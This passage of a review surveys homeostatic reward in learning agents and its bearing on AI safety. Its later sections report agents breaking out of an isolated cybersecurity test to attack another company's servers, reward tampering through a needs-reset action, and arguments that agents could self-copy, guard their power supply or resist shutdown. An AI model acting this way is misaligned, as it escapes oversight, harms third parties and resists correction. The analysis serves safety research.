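Separate learners deal with conflicts between the needs of a single agent. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, studied two agents, each with its own needs. Their simplest experiment copies a study in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to its partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

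Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor. The first receives only its own energy level as input. The second also receives its partner's, which they call cognitive empathy. In the third, which they call affective empathy, the possessor can't observe its partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive counts towards its own:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

In the fourth version, the possessor sees its partner's need, and that need also affects its reward. Only the third and fourth versions learned to share. The third passed food often and indiscriminately, while the fourth passed it mainly when the partner needed it. Seeing the partner's need did not produce helping on its own, but it made the help better targeted once that need affected the possessor's reward.

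The same pattern appeared when the agent with the food had to carry it along a corridor, and again in an open field where both agents could move. In the field, an accident could leave either agent unable to move until the other brought it food. Both were therefore likely to need rescuing at some point, but they learned to rescue each other only when their drives were linked.

In these experiments, a linked agent had direct access to its partner's true internal state. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) replaced this access with a list of five numbers that depends on the agent's energy, somewhat like a facial expression. The possessor learns a decoder that estimates its own energy from its own expression, then applies that decoder to its partner's expression.

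| Possessor in the corridor | Average steps both survived, trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's decoded state | 342 | 295 |
| Drive linked to the partner's | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Energy in the corridor falls by 0.003 per step, so a partner that starts at its setpoint and never eats dies after about 333 steps. A possessor that only saw its partner's need therefore did almost nothing for it. The decoder works because both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way, so it might mislead an agent whose partner had a different kind of body. Yoshida and Man did not expect the untrained decoder to help, and they leave the reason to later work.

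They conclude that agents motivated by self-regulation need this kind of link before they will help. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the result depends on how the reward function treats death. The episode ends for both agents when the partner starves, but drive-reduction reward does not penalize a well-fed possessor for this. With a large enough penalty for ending the episode, even a selfish possessor would have a reason to keep its partner alive. The link is also a form of reward for helping, since the designers put the partner's need into the possessor's objective and left the agents to learn how to help.

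### Active inference and the cost of sensing

Active inference is a rival framework in which an agent acts to make its observations match the ones it prefers. The designer gives each possible observation o a preferred probability P(o), and the surprise of an observation is −ln P(o). An animal that "expects" to be warm is surprised to be cold and acts to warm up.

Surprise and drive can be the same quantity. In the food-sharing experiment, Yoshida and Man gave high energy a preferred probability of 0.95 and low energy 0.05, and defined the drive as −ln P. The drive is therefore 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. For a continuous variable h whose preferred values form a bell curve of width σ around the setpoint h∗,

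−ln P(h) = (h − h∗)² / 2σ² + constant

This is the squared deviation from the setpoint, and a narrower curve gives the need more weight.

The frameworks differ more in how the agent chooses its actions. Most of the homeostatic agents above learn from experience which actions bring reward. An active inference agent uses a model of the world to predict the observations each plan would lead to, and scores the plan by those observations. In the full theory, a plan also scores better if it keeps observations informative about the agent's true state, whereas homeostatic agents get no direct reward for information.

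*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) uses active inference to study an agent that can't sense all its needs clearly at once. The agent lives in AffectWorld, a six-by-six grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. Its hunger and thirst are each scored from 5 (full) to 0 (dead), and both scores drop by one at every step. A third need, suffocation, worsens on water tiles but never kills the agent. A fourth signal stays constant and serves as a control.

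The agent has a fixed budget for sensing these four signals. If it splits the budget evenly, it reads each signal correctly 65% of the time. The attentive agent instead works out which need is probably most urgent and reads that signal correctly 90% of the time, which lowers its accuracy on each of the others to about 57%.

Across 11 layouts, the attentive agent survived to the end of 41.4% of its 60-step trials, compared with 19.9% for the agent that split its sensing budget evenly. An agent that sensed its least urgent need most clearly did worse than the even split, so uneven sensing doesn't help by itself. Even a planner that knew the true rules of the world survived only about 66% of trials.

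The doubling depends on the choice of layouts. In the hardest ones, the farther resource is six moves away but the agent dies of hunger or thirst in five, so every agent scored zero. The even-split agent also scored zero on all the medium-difficulty layouts. Grimbly and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the difference of 21.5 percentage points. On the easy layouts, an agent that always attended to hunger did as well as one that switched, but switching helped when the main need alternated between food and water.

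It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from sensing. The agent's planner uses the same accuracy figures to evaluate its plans, so a sharper signal can also give the urgent need more influence over its choice of action. About half of the benefit disappeared when Grimbly and colleagues withheld the adjusted figures from the planner. On easy layouts, an agent in which only the planner had them survived at least as well as the full version. An agent that simply gave more weight to its most urgent need might do equally well, and Grimbly and colleagues propose testing this next.

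Every agent in the study uses active inference, so the study doesn't compare active inference with homeostatic reinforcement learning. Grimbly and colleagues switched off the bonus for information in these runs, which removed one of the main differences between the two frameworks. A homeostatic agent could divide up its sensing in the same way.

### How large the experiments are

The training these agents need grows quickly with the difficulty of the body and the world. The agents in all four tasks below were trained with proximal policy optimisation.

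| Task | Internal variables per agent | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Eat or pass food | 1 | 25,000 |
| Carry food along a corridor | 1 | 1 million |
| Forage and rescue in an open field | 1 | 20 million |
| Walk and forage on four legs | 2 | up to 150 million |

The agent spent 150 million steps learning to balance two nutrients in one arena, which is almost three months of simulated life at 20 steps per second. The result is impressive as motor learning, since the agent starts without knowing how to walk, but modest as regulation, because a real animal manages many more variables and can't die thousands of times while it learns.

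We also can't tell from these tasks how training time grows with the number of needs, because three of them have one need and the fourth has two. Laurencon and colleagues warn that a large number of internal variables could prevent an agent from learning. Giving each need its own learner is the most promising solution so far, and the natural test is on a body that also has to learn to walk.

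## Does a homeostatic reward make an AI safer or give it feelings?

The agents described so far use setpoints to regulate their own internal states. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, proposes also giving setpoints to the tasks people assign to AI systems.

### The case for goals that can be met

A common worry in AI safety is an agent that maximises one quantity without limit. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because one more is always better. Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argue that living things rarely behave like this, because their needs have a right amount. (Three Laws is a pseudonym.) They suggest penalising an AI for the squared distance of each goal from its target:

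reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The weight wᵢ sets how much each goal matters. Suppose the target is 100 paperclips and the weight is 1. The AI scores −4 with 98 paperclips, 0 with 100 and −2,500 with 150. A 101st paperclip would lower its score, so it has a reason not to make one, unlike an agent whose reward levels off at 100.

Having several goals makes extreme behaviour even less attractive. Because each goal's distance from its target is squared, a correction is worth more the further the goal is from its target, just as food is worth more to a hungrier animal. The agent therefore turns to whichever goal is furthest from its target, and it can't make up for neglecting one goal by excelling at another. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, expects bounded goals to also weaken Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes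 a target. An agent with a bounded goal gains less from pushing a flawed measure to the extremes where it fails.

Pihlakas and Three Laws also expect an agent that has met its goals to sit idle and accept new ones. This is the weakest part of the case, because an agent that judges the future by its present targets has a reason to keep them. If it has 100 paperclips and learns that its target will soon be 200, its present formula predicts a penalty of 10,000 at every step for obeying the new target. Pihlakas and Three Laws answer that the designer should build in the assumption that targets change, but they accept that the details still need work and testing.

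### Can AI systems pursue such goals?

Pihlakas, with early help from Joel Pyykkö, built small grid worlds to test whether agents can handle bounded goals. More food is always better in one world, while in another the agent loses points whenever it has eaten too little or too much. The table gives average scores on layouts the agents had not seen. DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, had a million training steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, learned only from the feedback in its message history.

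| Agent | More food is better | Food has a right amount |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

DQN and the language model were as good as the hand-written rules at collecting food but no better than chance at regulating it. The language model had only one trial per world, while DQN had 100. Even when the layout stayed the same throughout, the best DQN agent scored −72.91.

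The agents in the previous section learned to regulate themselves, so reinforcement learning can produce this behavior. One possible reason for the difference is the reward. Those agents earned a reward for every reduction in drive, whereas Pihlakas's agents received a penalty while they were outside the acceptable range, which makes it harder to learn which action helped. Nobody has tested this explanation by switching the rewards in the same grid world.

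Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, ran similar tests on two language models, with ten runs of 100 steps per task. The models usually began well, then drifted into maximising one quantity and rarely recovered. An earlier account of the tests, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that the models mostly managed a single need but systematically failed to balance several.

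The tests show that a model can understand a bounded goal and still pursue it as if it had no bound. The models only received their targets as text, so the tests don't show what a homeostatic reward would do in training. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

### A few wants in charge of a large system

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that in a brain, a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system (*What AI can learn from hunger*, The Transmitter, 2026). Language models, by contrast, learn mostly from huge amounts of text and get their good behaviour from a final round of training, which Zador calls a veneer that is easy to strip away.

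Zador's main example is an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI, supposedly isolated from one another, were taking a cybersecurity test. They broke out, and roughly 700 joined a multi-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then resumed work when another urged it on. In Zador's terms, the agents knew that the attack was wrong but did not care. A system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does.

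Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents show the same gap between knowing and caring, in Zador's sense of the words, on a tiny scale. Agents that could observe a partner's hunger helped only when that hunger also counted towards their own drive. A drive is therefore one way to make an agent care about what it knows.

It is hard to choose what the drive should measure. An animal's body has sensors for glucose and temperature, but no sensor exists for unauthorised harm. A designer would have to train one, and the agent's drive would respond only to what that detector picked up. A strong drive does not prevent harm if it is the wrong drive. Hunger, for example, can lead a person to steal. Another weakness is that something can satisfy the drive's signal without meeting the need behind it, as cocaine can in the brain.

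### When an agent can reset its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether an artificial agent would similarly obtain reward by tampering with the signal that produces it, which is called wireheading. A homeostatic reward might seem safe from wireheading because the starting drive caps how much reward an agent can gain.

Metoyer's agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Reaching the goal quickly earns a task reward close to 1. The agent also earns drive-reduction reward for three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows at every step, up to a maximum of 1. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 0.75. That is the most the agent can earn from its needs. In some runs, Metoyer added an action that resets all three needs to zero.

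Agents learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. They learned to solve a second task, in which the agent unlocks a door to reach a ball, in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and in 20 of 20 without it.

The trained agents failed to learn the policy that would have earned them the most reward. An agent can reset its needs at the start, which earns 0.75, and then walk to the goal for almost 1 more. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first task, and the best such route, with one or two resets, always earned at least 1.46 after discounting. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, and the trained agents earned about 0.7.

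Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An untrained agent picking randomly among its seven actions presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode. This probably keeps its needs low enough to collect most of the 0.75 without learning anything. After that, the feedback mostly concerns when to press, and it may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, typically early in training, so they had the chance to learn from it.

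The agents did not press the reset button compulsively either. When needs grew slowly, they pressed it less often than they would have by acting at random, and their choices in general stayed close to random. This looks more like a failure to learn the task than like addiction.

Charging the agent for each reset solved the problem. The table shows one configuration, with the same 20 random seeds in every row.

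| Reward and actions | Runs solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 |
| Free reset | 1 |
| Reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Reset costs 1 | 20 |

In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so a penalty of 0.1 is well above what a reset is worth. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing at this penalty and mostly fail, but they recovered. Still, a designer can only penalize tampering they have foreseen and can detect.

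The table also shows that the needs helped when the agent couldn't reset them. The benefit came from rewarding the agent for picking up the key and opening the door. Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast, so homeostasis contributed little.

The cap did not prevent another exploit in runs without the reset. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents ended up repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. This too was a losing strategy, since the other two needs stayed near their maximum. No agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step. In the second task, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end.

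The needs in Metoyer's study represented steps in a task rather than the state of a body, so the result applies to bounded satisfaction signals in two small worlds with one learning algorithm. A robot that reset its battery gauge would still run out of power. It could learn from this only if running out of power reduced its reward. Drive-reduction reward alone does not penalise death, so a designer can't rely on the body to correct the signal.

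### Bounded reward and unbounded behaviour

Metoyer's agents behaved badly because they had learned poorly. A more serious objection, which applies to agents that learn well, is that limiting how much reward an agent can get doesn't limit what it will do to get it.

The best version of this objection comes from a reader's comment on Pihlakas and Three Laws' post. In the comment's example, an AI has the goal of keeping exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, but it is also lazy, so it won't build a fortress around the bin to make them slightly safer. It could still copy its code onto a rented server and delete the part that makes the copy lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability of 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Giving the AI other needs doesn't help, because the original can meet those needs while the copy builds the fortress.

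In a reply, Pihlakas accepts that this could happen and describes homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for safety. But Pihlakas disputes that the copy has no downside for the original, because the original would be responsible for any damage. Pihlakas also argues that a well-made copy would share the original's other goals and would stop building walls when doing so began to harm those goals, and that a sensible agent should expect someone to take the paperclips away, since people usually order them to use them.

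These answers depend on what the agent's reward includes. Legal responsibility restrains an agent only if it expects that being held responsible for the damage would set back its own goals. If the fortress harms people whose welfare isn't among those goals, the agent has no reason to stop.

The problem is worse for an agent whose supplies run down. Suppose an agent at its setpoint faces a 1% chance that someone will cut off its power supply and leave it with a drive of 25 from the next step on. By the formula for total reward, the cut-off would reduce the agent's total reward by 25, so the risk reduces it by 0.25 on average. Stockpiling batteries or guarding the power line is worthwhile if it reduces the agent's reward by less than that. A precaution that halves the risk adds 0.125 to the expected reward, the next halving adds 0.0625, and each further halving adds half as much as the one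 before, but never zero.

The limit on reward does help here, because it limits how much the agent will give up to protect itself from interruption. An agent with an unbounded goal could have far more to lose from an interruption, so it would give up far more to prevent one. But if a precaution requires giving up nothing, even a tiny gain is enough reason for an agent with limited reward to take it.

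Pihlakas and Three Laws concede part of this, noting that needs such as the desire for novelty are limited on any given day but return the next, and that instrumental goals such as accumulating money or guarding against future risks can have no natural limit. They suggest giving such goals diminishing returns. That would slow an agent's pursuit of money, but the precautions above already have diminishing returns, and the agent stops taking them only because of their downsides.

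Switching an agent off is different from cutting off its supplies. An agent with all its needs met loses no drive-reduction reward when someone turns it off, which is what Pihlakas and Three Laws aim for. But if the designer adds a penalty for dying so that a robot keeps itself alive, the robot also has a reason to resist being switched off. The designer could exempt authorised shutdowns from this penalty, but a robot facing a long shortage would then score better by getting someone to switch it off.

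Another commenter on the post thinks that homeostatic design suits agents of roughly human ability that can't make many copies of themselves. This seems right, because extreme precautions take such agents a lot of effort and people can still notice and correct them. The argument is much weaker for an agent that can find precautions so easy that even a tiny gain makes them worth taking.

### Could such an agent feel anything?

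Keramati and Gutkin made no claim about consciousness in their 2014 paper. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio went further in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), where they proposed that machines with vulnerable bodies could have something like feelings. They built on Damasio's view that feelings arise from the regulation of the body.

An agent can regulate a variable without depending on it to keep operating, and it can depend on a variable without feeling anything. Researchers can test for regulation by checking whether the agent corrects deviations, and for dependence by letting the variable drift and seeing what stops working, but neither test shows whether the agent feels anything.

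Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a loop in which the internal state affects the agent's ability to regulate that state. In their words, "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". A sick animal that is too weak to hunt is vulnerable in this sense.

Most of their own agents do not fit the definition. In the corridor experiment, an agent that is nearly starved moves and eats as well as one that is full, until the episode suddenly ends. Low energy impairs an agent only in the open field, where it leaves the agent unable to move. Laurencon and colleagues' 2021 agent fits the definition better, since fatigue gradually limits what it can do.

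Most people's intuitions suggest that vulnerability isn't enough for feeling. A drone whose motors weaken as its battery drains is vulnerable by this definition, because the low battery makes it harder for the drone to fly back to its charger, but few people would say that it feels hungry. Man and Damasio's proposal therefore needs a further condition, such as a particular way of representing the body's state.

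A sceptic can also object that nothing is at stake for an agent whose "hunger" is only a stored number. In the four-legged agent's program, the level of red nutrient matters only because a rule ends the episode when it falls to −1. If the designers deleted that rule, the agent would keep walking at −2. A rat needs no such rule, because its brain cells stop working when its glucose falls far enough. A robot that runs on its own battery is closer to the rat, because its computer stops when the charge runs out.

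Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, recommends that engineers build such agents but takes a position close to the sceptic's. Candia-Rivera counts a variable as interoceptive only if it helps to control behaviour, which excludes a temperature reading that a machine merely records. In Candia-Rivera's view, even agents with interoceptive variables have only computational stand-ins for concern, and nothing matters to them as it does to a living being. Candia-Rivera also states that internal regulation does not imply subjective experience.

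The sceptic's argument is strong against the claim that a variable matters to the agent's continued operation, but weaker against the possibility that the agent feels something. Someone who thinks feeling depends on how a system processes information, and not on what it is made of, could accept that a simulated body is enough if the processing is right. This disagreement is about the nature of consciousness, and building better homeostatic agents won't settle it.

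In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) argues that current AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, even when they pursue goals their designers never intended, whereas living things have purposes of their own. Shea does not think that having such purposes requires living tissue, so future AI systems could acquire them, and Shea sees tiny hints of this already.

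Homeostatic agents are an interesting case for this argument because their goals concern their own condition. But their designers chose the setpoints and wrote the reward, so a drive to keep a battery charged is as much imposed as a drive to make paperclips. Having a purpose of one's own is also different from feeling, since someone could believe that a bacterium has its own purposes without believing that it feels anything.

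Shea thinks people can choose to keep developing AI as a tool, with living things remaining the only source of purposes. Man and Damasio instead propose machines that have something of their own to protect. Such a machine would have more reason to resist being switched off. If it could feel, training it would also raise a moral problem, because agents like the four-legged one learn by repeatedly starving or overeating.
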